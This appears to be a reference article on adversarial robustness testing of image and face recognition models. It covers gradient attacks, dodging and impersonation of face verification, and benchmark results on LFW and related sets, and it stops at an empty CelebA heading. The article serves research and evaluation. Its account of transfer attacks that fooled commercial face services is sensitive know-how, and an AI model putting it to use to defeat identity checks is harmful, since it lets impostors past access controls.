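# Datasets for testing adversarial robustness: LFW, CelebA, MEDS-II, Multi-PIE, CIFAR-10 and MNIST

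## What does it mean to measure adversarial robustness on a dataset?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone has altered its input to mislead it. To measure it on a dataset, researchers take labelled images, let an attack alter each one within a fixed limit, and count how many the model still gets right. The result depends on the model, the attack and the images. Researchers have run such tests on four face datasets (Labeled Faces in the Wild or LFW, CelebA, MEDS-II and Multi-PIE) and two general image benchmarks (CIFAR-10 and MNIST). The six differ in size, colour, who took the pictures and the task the model has to perform.

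### Adversarial examples and how an attack finds them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer on it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label of their choosing, and for every network and sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random noise is far less damaging. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while the computed changes, at about a sixteenth of that strength, brought it to zero.

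Most attacks use the gradient to find such a change. A network is trained using a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong and low when it is right. Training calculates how the loss changes with each of the network's internal weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

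The simplest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the size of the step. The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel. The method uses only the sign of each number, moving every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

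Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of this crude step to the nearly linear behavior of networks. In a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε · m · n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels (the size of an MNIST digit), an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, the total moves by 3.9, although no pixel moves by more than 0.1. Random noise has little effect because its increases and decreases mostly cancel out.

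A stronger attack takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the standard form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The attack starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the original image. It takes a step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and steps again. The symbol Π stands for projection, which sets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the limit is 8 and each step is 2. If the attack starts from the original image and always increases this pixel, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, and projection returns it to 108. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 and a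 limit of 8. Seven steps can move a pixel by up to 14, so projection is needed to keep it within the limit.

All of this requires the model's weights. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, and black-box otherwise. A black-box attacker can still compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the target, which is called a transfer attack. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that images that fooled one MNIST network every time also fooled a second, smaller network in 20.3% of cases, while stronger random noise caused the second network no errors.

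Defenders can use the same methods. In adversarial training, they generate adversarial examples against the model as it learns and train it on them. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a nested optimization problem: finding the weights that minimize the highest loss any permitted change to the image can produce. Other defenders leave the model unchanged and add a detector, a separate model that classifies images as adversarially altered or not.

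### Budgets, norms and pixel scales

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make to an image. Readers need to know the norm and the pixel scale to interpret its value.

The norm measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, sets the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. *VanillaBench* (2026) still ranks it as the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. An attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly can change each value by 0.009, a little over two grey levels out of 255. If the attacker puts the whole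 budget into one value, that value can change by half the full range, far more than the L∞ limit of 8/255. The even share shrinks as the number of values grows, so the same L2 budget is not equivalent for images of different sizes.

Perturbation budgets are easy to misread because papers report them on different pixel scales. Digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs then divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues use both scales in one paper, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST on the 0 to 1 scale and 8 for CIFAR-10 on the 0 to 255 scale. Dividing 8 by 255 gives about 0.031, so the usual MNIST budget is nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 one. The larger budget is tolerable because MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. Multiplying or dividing by 255 does not always make budgets comparable. Goodfellow and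 colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.1, but they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the range from black to white.

Researchers also keep the budget small enough that the correct answer should stay the same for every permitted change. Otherwise, a model that changes its answer might be correct. Mądry and colleagues give the extreme case of an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the range, and who can therefore turn any picture into a uniform grey square that no classifier could identify reliably.

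### Three tasks

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are classification datasets. A model scores each of the ten classes and predicts the one with the highest score. An attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class or, in a targeted attack, the specific wrong class the attacker chose.

CelebA is mostly a dataset for attribute prediction. According to the *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page from MMLAB, the lab that built it, every photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person wears glasses. A model gives up to 40 answers for each picture, and an attacker can try to flip one or several of them. Accuracy on CelebA isn't directly comparable to accuracy on CIFAR-10, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no answers right but only a tenth of CIFAR-10.

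LFW, MEDS-II and Multi-PIE serve mainly for face verification, which means deciding whether two face images show the same person. A classifier with one class per person would be of little use here, since a working system has to compare people who were absent from its training data. The model instead computes an embedding, a list of numbers, for each image, and the system compares the two lists. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a robustness benchmark for face recognition, state the rule this way:

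D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖², and the answer is "same person" if D(x₁, x₂) < δ

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, D is the squared distance between two embeddings and δ is the threshold. Models usually scale their embeddings to length 1, so D lies between 0 (identical) and 4 (opposite). The best threshold depends on the model. Across the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested on LFW, it ranged from 1.083 to 1.683.

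To illustrate the rule, suppose a model's embeddings have only two numbers. Anna's stored photograph has the embedding (1, 0), a new photograph of Anna has (0.8, 0.6), and a photograph of Ben has (0, 1). The squared distance from Anna's stored photograph is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 for her new photograph and 1² + 1² = 2 for Ben's. With a threshold of 1.4, the system accepts Anna and rejects Ben.

An attacker can want either of two things. Dodging stops a person being matched to themselves, and impersonation gets a person matched to someone else. Yang and colleagues write the two attacks as mirror images, where x is the picture the attacker may alter and xʳ is the reference picture, which stays as it is:

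- Dodging: choose x′ to maximise D(x′, xʳ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
- Impersonation: choose x′ to minimise D(x′, xʳ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

If Anna alters the new photograph until its embedding becomes (0.28, 0.96), the distance to the stored one rises to 1.44 and the system no longer recognises Anna. If Ben alters a picture until its embedding becomes (0.6, 0.8), the distance to Anna's falls to 0.8 and the system accepts Ben as Anna. Both use the attacks described above, but with steps that change the distance D instead of the loss, increasing it for dodging and decreasing it for impersonation. Some papers call dodging "evasion", but Vakhshiteh and colleagues use that word for any attack that alters the input at test time and not the training data.

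### What the scores count

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under an attack that stays within the budget. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and an attack turns 350 of those 900 into errors. That leaves 550 correct, so robust accuracy is 55%.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images or pairs on which the attacker gets the wrong answer they wanted. The rate depends on what is counted, so it is hard to compare with others if that isn't stated. In the example just given, the attacker could leave out the 100 answers that were wrong from the start and report 350 out of 900, or 39%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. Yang and colleagues count over all pairs in the test, as in the second calculation, so their success rate is one minus the accuracy under attack.

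Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Checking every change is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers run an attack instead. An attack can miss changes that would fool the model, so the published figure is an upper bound and can be well above the true value. With the same budget throughout, Mądry and colleagues measured one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench tightens the bound with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of the leaderboard because those bounds are often far below the true value.

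Verification needs its own measures because a system can make two kinds of error. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostor pairs (images of two different people) that the system accepts as the same person. If it accepts 10 of 1,000 impostor pairs, the FAR is 1%. The genuine accept rate (GAR) is the share of genuine pairs (two images of one person) that it accepts. If it accepts 950 of 1,000 genuine pairs, the GAR is 95%, and it falsely rejects the other 5%. Raising the threshold δ makes the system more lenient, which increases both the FAR and the GAR. If a slightly higher threshold raises false accepts to 3% and lowers false rejects to 3%, the two error rates are equal, and their shared value of 3% is the equal error rate (EER).

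Dodging lowers the genuine accept rate (GAR), and impersonation raises the false accept rate (FAR). If a system accepts 400 of the 1,000 impostor pairs after the pictures are altered, the FAR under attack is 40% at a threshold that gave 1% before. An equal error rate (EER) computed on attacked pairs is harder to interpret because it uses the threshold at which the two error rates are equal after the attack. A real system's operator has to fix the threshold beforehand, and the error rate at that threshold can be much higher than the EER.

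### The six datasets

The makers of these datasets had very different degrees of control over the pictures. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues took the pictures for *Labeled Faces in the Wild* from news articles on the web; UCF's *LFW* listing dates their report to October 2007. MMLAB also collected CelebA from the Internet. The image size in the table comes from UCF's *CelebA* entry. For *Multi-PIE*, Gross, Matthews and colleagues (2010) had far more control, seating people in a room with 15 cameras and 18 flashes. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) began taking orders for the dataset in October 2009. MEDS-II consists of police photographs of people who had since died. *NIST Special Database 32 Multiple Encounter Dataset II (MEDS-II)* (Founds, Orlans and colleagues, 2011) explains that the FBI supplied the data, the research company MITRE prepared it, and the US standards institute NIST released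 it.

The two general benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, are selections from larger collections. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, which the University of California, Irvine, dates to 2009 in its dataset repository. LeCun, Cortes and Burges took the images in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits* from a larger NIST set. The originals were pure black and white, and the grey levels in MNIST come only from smoothing during resizing, according to Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*.

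The image sizes below are those of the distributed files, but the attacked images may be smaller. For example, Yang and colleagues crop the LFW faces and resize them to 112 × 112 pixels.

| Dataset | Year | Maker | Images | People or classes | Image size (pixels) | Origin of the images | Usual robustness task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 2007 | Huang and colleagues, University of Massachusetts | 13,233 | 5,749 people | 250 × 250 | News photographs from the web | Face verification |
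| CelebA | 2015 | MMLAB, Chinese University of Hong Kong | 202,599 | 10,177 people; 40 yes-or-no attributes | 178 × 218 | Celebrity photographs from the Internet | Attribute prediction |
| MEDS-II | 2011 | MITRE, for the FBI and NIST | 1,309 | 518 people | Varies; about 70% near 0.3 megapixels | Police photographs | Face verification |
| Multi-PIE | 2009 | Carnegie Mellon University | 755,370 | 337 people | 3072 × 2048 for the high-resolution portraits | Studio, with fixed cameras and flashes | Face verification |
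| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, University of Toronto | 60,000 | 10 classes of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | Selection from 80 Million Tiny Images | Classification |
| MNIST | 1990s | LeCun, Cortes and Burges | 70,000 | 10 digits | 28 × 28, grey | Handwritten digits from NIST collections | Classification |

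## What is in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and how do face recognition systems fare on it under attack?

LFW is the most widely used benchmark for face verification on still images, according to Yang and colleagues. Good systems judge more than 99% of its test pairs correctly, but an attacker who knows everything about an undefended system can typically reverse a judgement by changing each pixel value by one or two grey levels out of 255. Both results come from the same 6,000 pairs of photographs, and accuracy is so high partly because of how LFW's creators chose those pairs.

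### News photographs, filtered by a face detector

Huang and colleagues built LFW from Faces in the Wild, a collection that researchers at Berkeley had made by matching faces in news photographs to names in the captions. Only 77% of its labels were correct, and it contained many duplicates. Huang and colleagues ran the Viola-Jones face detector, a standard program at the time, on the photographs and removed its false detections by hand. They also removed anyone they could not name, as well as duplicates, including recropped or recompressed copies of the same original. They then enlarged each detected region by a factor of 2.2 in both directions, to include hair and background, and resized it to 250 × 250 pixels. Where the enlarged region extended past the edge of the photograph, they filled the gap with black.

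LFW contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, with George W. Bush appearing in the most. Only 1,680 of these people have two or more images and can supply genuine pairs (two images of the same person).

"In the wild" means that nobody took the pictures for a face recognition study. The same athlete may appear once during a match and once at a press conference, in different light and clothes and with a different expression. Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that this variety has limits. The Viola-Jones detector mostly finds faces turned towards the camera, so LFW has few side views and few faces seen from above or below. News photographs are also seldom very dark.

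Huang and colleagues distribute LFW in four versions, the original images and three "aligned" sets in which software has brought the faces into a common position. Most verification algorithms do better on the two best-aligned sets. Many systems also align images themselves before computing an embedding, so an attacker who alters an image for one system cannot be sure that the changed pixels will be in the same place after another system aligns it.

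### Pairs, folds and training rules

Huang and colleagues organised the image pairs into two "Views". View 1 is for development, and researchers may use it as often as they like. It has 2,200 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them genuine. View 2 is for the score they publish, and its 6,000 pairs are split into ten folds, each with 300 genuine and 300 impostor pairs. No person appears in more than one fold.

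A researcher trains on nine folds, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has served once as the test. The published accuracy is the mean of the ten results, together with its standard error:

μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10  and  SE = σ / √10

Here pᵢ is the accuracy on fold i and σ is the standard deviation of the ten accuracies. If σ is 0.3 percentage points, the standard error is about 0.1 points, so a difference between 99.5% and 99.6% means very little. Huang and colleagues wanted researchers to use View 2 only once per method, because anyone who tries several models on it and reports the best will overstate the accuracy. They agreed that secret test pairs would be the best safeguard, but published the pairs for practical reasons.

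The rules also cover training data. In 2007 there were two. Suppose the training set has one genuine pair, A and B, and another, C and D, and all four pictures show George Bush. Under the "unrestricted" rule a researcher may use the name to add the pair A and C. Under the "image-restricted" rule the researcher may not. These rules assumed that everyone would train on LFW alone, and many soon stopped doing so. In 2014 Huang and colleagues therefore defined six protocols:

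| Protocol | "Same" or "different" labels from LFW | Names from LFW | Images from outside LFW | Names or "same/different" labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | No | No | Yes | No |
| Image-restricted, no outside data | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unrestricted, no outside data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Image-restricted, label-free outside data | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted, label-free outside data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
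| Unrestricted with labeled outside data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LFW has no image-restricted protocol with labelled outside data, because its names add too little to be worth restricting when a researcher already has many named faces from elsewhere.

Modern systems all belong in the last row because they learn from very large collections of named faces. CASIA-WebFace, one of the smaller ones, has 494,414 images of 10,575 people, more than 37 times as many images as LFW. Only the last protocol allows training to use the names to identify pictures of the same person, and it still forbids training on anyone who appears in an LFW test set. With these models, LFW is usually used for little more than setting a threshold and testing. Two models with the same LFW score may have learned from collections of very different size and quality, so a difference in their robustness need not come from the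 network design or the defence.

### Why a clean score above 99% says little

Some of the labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues count six incorrectly labelled genuine pairs in View 2 but list seven: three in fold 1, three in fold 5 and one in fold 7. The two pictures labelled Debra Messing, for example, show different women. The dataset's makers have left the errors in place and ask researchers not to correct them, so that new results stay comparable with old ones. A system that judged all 6,000 pairs correctly would therefore score 99.88%, because seven of its answers would be marked wrong. The best models that Yang and colleagues tested reached 99.7%, or about 18 errors, several of which may be labelling errors.

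A bigger problem is that Huang and colleagues made the impostor pairs by picking two people at random and then one picture of each. Two random people from the news often differ in sex, age, hair or skin colour, so a system can tell them apart without comparing their faces in detail. The pairs simulate an impostor who tries a random stranger's account, whereas a determined impostor would look for a victim who resembles them.

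Weihong Deng and colleagues built Fine-grained LFW (FGLFW) in 2017 to test that case. They had crowd workers find 3,000 pairs of similar-looking people among the LFW images to replace the 3,000 random impostor pairs. The pictures are unaltered, so FGLFW is a harder test of recognition, not a test of adversarial robustness. Look-alikes do matter for attacks, though. If a system's threshold is a squared distance of 1.4, an attacker has to reduce the distance by 0.6 for two random people whose embeddings are 2.0 apart, but by only 0.2 for two look-alikes 1.6 apart. The attacks on LFW described below keep the random impostor pairs, so their results probably make impersonation look harder than it would be for an attacker who can choose the victim.

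LFW's creators published it to help research on verification, and they warn against using it to vet a commercial product before deployment. Checking whether two pictures show the same person is a different problem from finding one person among many, and good results on the first are weak evidence of good results on the second. LFW also has few pictures with poor lighting, extreme poses, covered faces or low resolution, and some groups of people hardly appear in it. The creators add that it is too small to test software thoroughly.

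### RobFR: how small a change is enough?

Yang and colleagues designed the RobFR benchmark to find the smallest change that fools each model. They began with 15 undefended models. Four were the well-known public models FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. The other 11 allow separate comparisons of network design and training loss. Six use different designs with the same loss, and five use one design, IResNet50, with different losses. The models have between 1.2 million and almost 44 million weights.

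The test on LFW runs as follows:

1. For each model, Yang and colleagues compute the threshold that works best on LFW.
2. They use the 3,000 genuine pairs for dodging and the 3,000 impostor pairs for impersonation.
3. They attack each pair with several methods. The main iterative one, the basic iterative method (BIM), takes 20 small gradient steps. It closely resembles the projected gradient descent of Mądry and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues report that the two perform about equally well.
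4. They raise the budget until the attack succeeds, then narrow it down with ten rounds of binary search.
5. They report the median of the smallest successful budgets.

Step 4 solves this problem for every pair:

minimise ε, subject to C(x′, xʳ) ≠ y, where x′ is the picture that the attack produces within the budget ε

C is the system's verdict, 1 for "same person" and 0 for "different", and y is the correct verdict. If an attack fails with a budget of 1 grey level and succeeds with 2, the search tries 1.5 next, then 1.25 if that succeeds or 1.75 if it fails. Each round halves the interval, so after ten rounds it is about a thousandth of a grey level wide. With the median budget, the attack succeeds on half the pairs.

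The table gives the L∞ results for BIM, in grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255. The first six rows are undefended models, and the last five are defences.

| Model or defence | Clean accuracy on LFW | Median change for dodging | Median change for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.53 | 1.20 |
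| Softmax-IR | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 |

None of the 15 undefended models was close to safe. The median change needed to dodge each one was between 1.06 and 1.78 grey levels, far below what a person would notice. Yang and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models are not substantially more robust. That is fair, because the differences between models are small compared with what a defence can do, although the least accurate model, SphereFace, was also the easiest to dodge, and the three models with 99.7% accuracy were among the four hardest. Network design mattered more than the training loss, and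 larger networks tended to be more robust than the light ones made for phones.

In Yang and colleagues' white-box tests using BIM in the L∞ norm, impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging for all of the 15 models except FaceNet. This contradicts the usual view, which Yang and colleagues share, that impersonation is the harder attack. The threshold may be part of the reason. The embeddings of two unrelated people tend to lie at a squared distance near 2, and ShuffleNetV1 accepts any pair below 1.619 as a match, so an impostor's embedding doesn't have to move far. The threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because impersonation was also easier than dodging on AM-IR, the model with the lowest threshold.

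As on CIFAR-10, a single-step attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The fast gradient sign method needed a median change of 1.97 grey levels for dodging attacks on ArcFace, while BIM, which is iterative, needed 1.53.

### What the defences cost

Adversarial training was the only defence in RobFR that raised the median change needed for an attack above 10 grey levels. Yang and colleagues trained the network on CASIA-WebFace against changes of up to 8 grey levels, using nine gradient steps for each image. The median for dodging was 10.34, nearly seven times ArcFace's.

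The defense lowered clean accuracy to 91.3%, or about 520 wrong answers on the 6,000 pairs, compared with between 18 and 108 for the undefended models. When Yang and colleagues combined adversarial training with four losses designed for faces, clean accuracy was lower still, between 85.0% and 88.9%. A door lock that made this many mistakes with honest users would be hard to sell, even if it resisted attacks. The loss in accuracy may well be larger on harder impostor pairs, since most of LFW's are easy.

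The gain also depends on the norm. Yang and colleagues report L2 changes as ‖x′ − x‖₂ / √d, where d is the number of pixel values, so that images of different sizes can be compared. On this scale, the median change for dodging under BIM was 0.83 for ArcFace and 2.37 for the adversarially trained model, less than a threefold improvement. That model had been trained only on L∞ changes.

The defences that need less computation alter the picture before it reaches the model. JPEG compression removes fine detail, bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, and the third method randomly resizes and pads the image. They barely reduce accuracy on clean images. JPEG compression looks useful against BIM, where dodging takes a median L2 change of 1.36. Against a stronger attack, adapted from Carlini and Wagner's method, the figure drops to 0.75, which is within the range of 0.54 to 0.85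 for undefended models.

That stronger attack needed some redesign for faces. The original works on the scores that a classifier gives to its classes, and a face recognition model has no such scores at test time. For dodging, Yang and colleagues instead search for the picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(δ − D(x′, xʳ), 0)

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive while the distance D is below the threshold δ, so it pushes the two embeddings apart until the system classifies the pair as different, and then it becomes zero. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

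All this assumes a white-box attacker. Yang and colleagues also ran transfer attacks between the models, with a budget of 8 grey levels. They found that face recognition models rely on different parts of the face, so a change computed on one model may touch regions that another ignores. To address this, they used landmark-guided cutout, which covers four small squares at random positions around features such as the eyes and nose in each step of the attack, so that the changes it finds don't depend on any single region. With this method, they fooled Microsoft's commercial service on 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts, without knowing how the service worked. Tencent's service was fooled less often, but Yang and colleagues still didn't consider it reliable. Both companies may have changed their models since. The overall pattern was similar on three other face datasets.

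### TALFW: a fixed set of altered pictures

Running RobFR takes access to a model, some skill and a lot of computing. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) released a simpler test called Transferable Adversarial LFW (TALFW). They altered LFW pictures once to try to fool models they had never seen. Researchers can test a system on TALFW exactly as they would on LFW.

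For this to work, the changes must transfer between models, so Zhong and Deng first looked for the attack that transfers best. They used 10,000 impostor pairs from two other face collections, limited the changes to 10 grey levels, and set thresholds on LFW. Attacks on the distance between embeddings worked much better than attacks on the class scores that a model produces during training. When images altered to fool a model trained on the VGGFace2 collection were tested on one trained on CASIA-WebFace, an iterative attack on class scores achieved impersonation on 31.9% of pairs, compared with 66.0% for the same kind of attack on embeddings. Zhong and Deng suggest that different face models have similar embeddings even when they were trained on mostly different people and so have mostly different classes.

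They then made the attack less dependent on the model it starts from. At each step they shift, rotate or rescale the picture and keep some of the direction of earlier steps. They also switch off a random fraction of the signals inside the network (dropout), so that each step uses a slightly different model. Together, these changes raised the success rate from VGGFace2 to WebFace from 66.0% to 96.8%. In the hardest direction, from a WebFace model to one trained on the larger MS-Celeb-1M, the rate rose from 5.0% to 64.0%. Dropout, their own contribution, accounts for the smaller part of these gains, since the two rates were already 91.9% and 50.2% without it.

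Zhong and Deng built TALFW from the 6,000 test pairs, which involve only 7,701 of LFW's images. They used an algorithm to pick as few images as possible while covering as many pairs as possible, and altered 4,069 images in total. They computed each change on an aligned face, then reversed the alignment and put the altered face back into the original 250 × 250 picture, so that systems with different alignment methods can still use the pictures. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, and face detectors found the faces as reliably as before.

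The accuracies fell steeply:

| System, from least to most accurate on TALFW | Kind | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, small version (MobileNet) | Public model | 99.35% | 50.77% |
| ResNet-50 without a defence | Baseline for the defences | 99.78% | 54.15% |
| SphereFace | Public model | 99.27% | 62.47% |
| ArcFace, large version (ResNet-100) | Public model | 99.82% | 63.45% |
| Amazon | Commercial service | 99.47% | 69.28% |
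| Center-loss | Public model | 98.78% | 70.65% |
| Microsoft | Commercial service | 98.12% | 70.93% |
| VGGFace2 | Public model | 99.43% | 71.47% |
| Baidu | Commercial service | 97.72% | 72.07% |
| Face++ | Commercial service | 96.95% | 73.90% |
| ResNet-50 with JPEG compression | Defence | 99.55% | 73.93% |
| ResNet-50 with Gaussian blur | Defence | 99.57% | 77.95% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | Defence | 99.62% | 82.17% |

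Half of the pairs are genuine, so a system that always answered "different" would score 50%. The smaller ArcFace model did no better. These figures may even overstate how well the systems resist attack. TALFW follows LFW's protocol, and if a researcher chooses the threshold on nine folds of altered pairs, accuracy can hardly fall below 50%, because a threshold that rejects every pair is always available. If an operator had set the threshold on clean pictures, accuracy could fall below 50%.

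The four commercial services received each pair once and gave the attacker no feedback, but their accuracy was still 23 to 30 percentage points lower on TALFW than on LFW. Their ranking was also exactly reversed, with Amazon's service falling from first on LFW to last on TALFW and Face++ rising from last to first. With only four services this could be chance, but it is a good reason not to choose a supplier by its LFW score. Combining all four raised accuracy on LFW to 99.65% but did not improve robustness, with 72.33% accuracy on TALFW.

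After adversarial training, clean accuracy on LFW fell to 91.3% in RobFR (Yang and colleagues) but stayed at 99.62% in TALFW (Zhong and Deng). The two studies had different aims. Zhong and Deng accepted only defended models that stayed above 99% on LFW, then tested them on pictures altered in advance. Yang and colleagues trained against a fixed budget of 8 grey levels and let the attacker target the defended model directly. Zhong and Deng's milder training weakens some attacks transferred from other models, but the TALFW result doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who knows the model.

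The result for Gaussian blur shows the same weakness of a fixed set. Slightly blurring each picture raised accuracy on TALFW from 54% to 78%, most of the gain from adversarial training, without any retraining. An attacker who knew about the blur could compute changes that survive it, but the images in a fixed set can't be adapted to the defence. A good score on TALFW is therefore necessary for robustness but far from sufficient.

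### LFW-C and LFW-V: damage without an attacker

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests robustness to accidental changes in images, using two new versions of LFW. LFW-C has 20 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur, sensor noise and objects that hide part of the face. LFW-V has ten changes of appearance, such as age, expression, head pose and makeup. Each corruption and change comes in five strengths. They aren't computed to fool a particular model, so the results measure robustness in a looser sense than results from the attacks above.

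Kang and colleagues tested 19 models, the 15 from RobFR and four newer ones from 2022 to 2024. On clean LFW the newer models scored between 99.75% and 99.83%, close to the maximum that the wrong labels allow. Averaged over the 20 corruptions, accuracy ranged from 84.6% for SphereFace to 95.2% for AdaFace, one of the newer models. Clean accuracy was otherwise a poor predictor of how models ranked on corrupted pictures. TopoFR, the most recent model, scored 99.78% on clean pictures and 92.5% on corrupted ones, about the same as FaceNet from 2015. Noise lowered accuracy the most. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, reduced TopoFR's accuracy to 70.7% and ShuffleNet's to 59.5%.

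Commercial services often failed before the recognition step because they could not find a face. Across the corruptions, Aliyun's service rejected 35% of the samples, iFLYTEK's 26% and Tencent's 20%. Aliyun's rejected every sample with salt-and-pepper noise. With rejections counted as errors, average accuracy was 64% for Aliyun, 70% for iFLYTEK and 79% for Tencent. Tencent's service was right on 97% of the samples it accepted, so a supplier that quoted only this figure would hide most of the failures. For an access system, though, a rejection is a safer mistake than letting in the wrong person.

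The changes of appearance in LFW-V reduced accuracy less. All 19 models averaged between 94.8% and 97.5%, and those with the best clean accuracy generally did best. Kang and colleagues single out ageing as the most harmful change, but AdaFace scored between 96.5% and 96.8% on each of the eight changes of age, expression and pose, and 99.3% or more with makeup and accessories. Closing someone's mouth seems unlikely to hide their identity almost as much as ageing them. Part of the loss may come from the editing itself, because Kang and colleagues made those eight changes with one generative editing technique and added makeup and accessories with different tools.

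Kang and colleagues tested defences against adversarial attacks, namely adversarial training and input transformations, on the corrupted pictures and found only small improvements. Programs that restore damaged images helped with noise but made some other corruptions worse, apparently by disturbing features that the recognition model needs. Kang and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that process both images and text. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged 98.98% of a set of corrupted pairs correctly, while two open models scored 50% and 52%, no better than guessing. All the percentages reported for these models are multiples of 1/98, which suggests a sample of only about a hundred pairs, too few to compare with results on thousands.

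### RobFace: a faster test, from 2025

*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) notes that face recognition systems are nearly perfectly accurate, but small changes can still overturn their predictions. Its test suite, RobFace, builds on the idea behind TALFW and tries to fix two of its faults. TALFW has only one kind of change, and its pictures were chosen to do as much damage as possible, so the score does not measure how a system would do under a full attack with a given budget.

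RobFace has a separate group of altered pairs for each kind of change. Some changes stay within an L∞ or L2 budget. Others add glasses, a sticker or a face mask, distort the image as a lens would, or alter the pose, the lighting or the person's age. Zhang and Sun build each group in two stages. They first generate many candidates that might fool several systems. Then they select a combination on which the scores of a set of systems match, as closely as possible, their scores under slower reference methods, such as a full white-box attack. They check the match on systems not used in the selection.

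One group in the suite has 2,334 pairs in which glasses cover no more than 5% of the image. A system's robustness to such glasses is the share of these pairs that it judges correctly. The test needs no gradients or search, so it works on products whose inner workings are secret. Zhang and Sun report that it is more than 200 times faster than existing methods, and that its scores are consistent with those methods for each kind of change.

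The suite is fast because it estimates what an attack would achieve from a correlation observed across existing systems. A new system with an unusual defence might break that correlation, much as blur does on TALFW. A developer could also train a system on the published pairs and get a high score without making it more robust. Zhang and Sun foresaw this problem and added an option to vary the test pairs at random, using a number that the tester keeps secret.

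## What does CelebA test that LFW does not?

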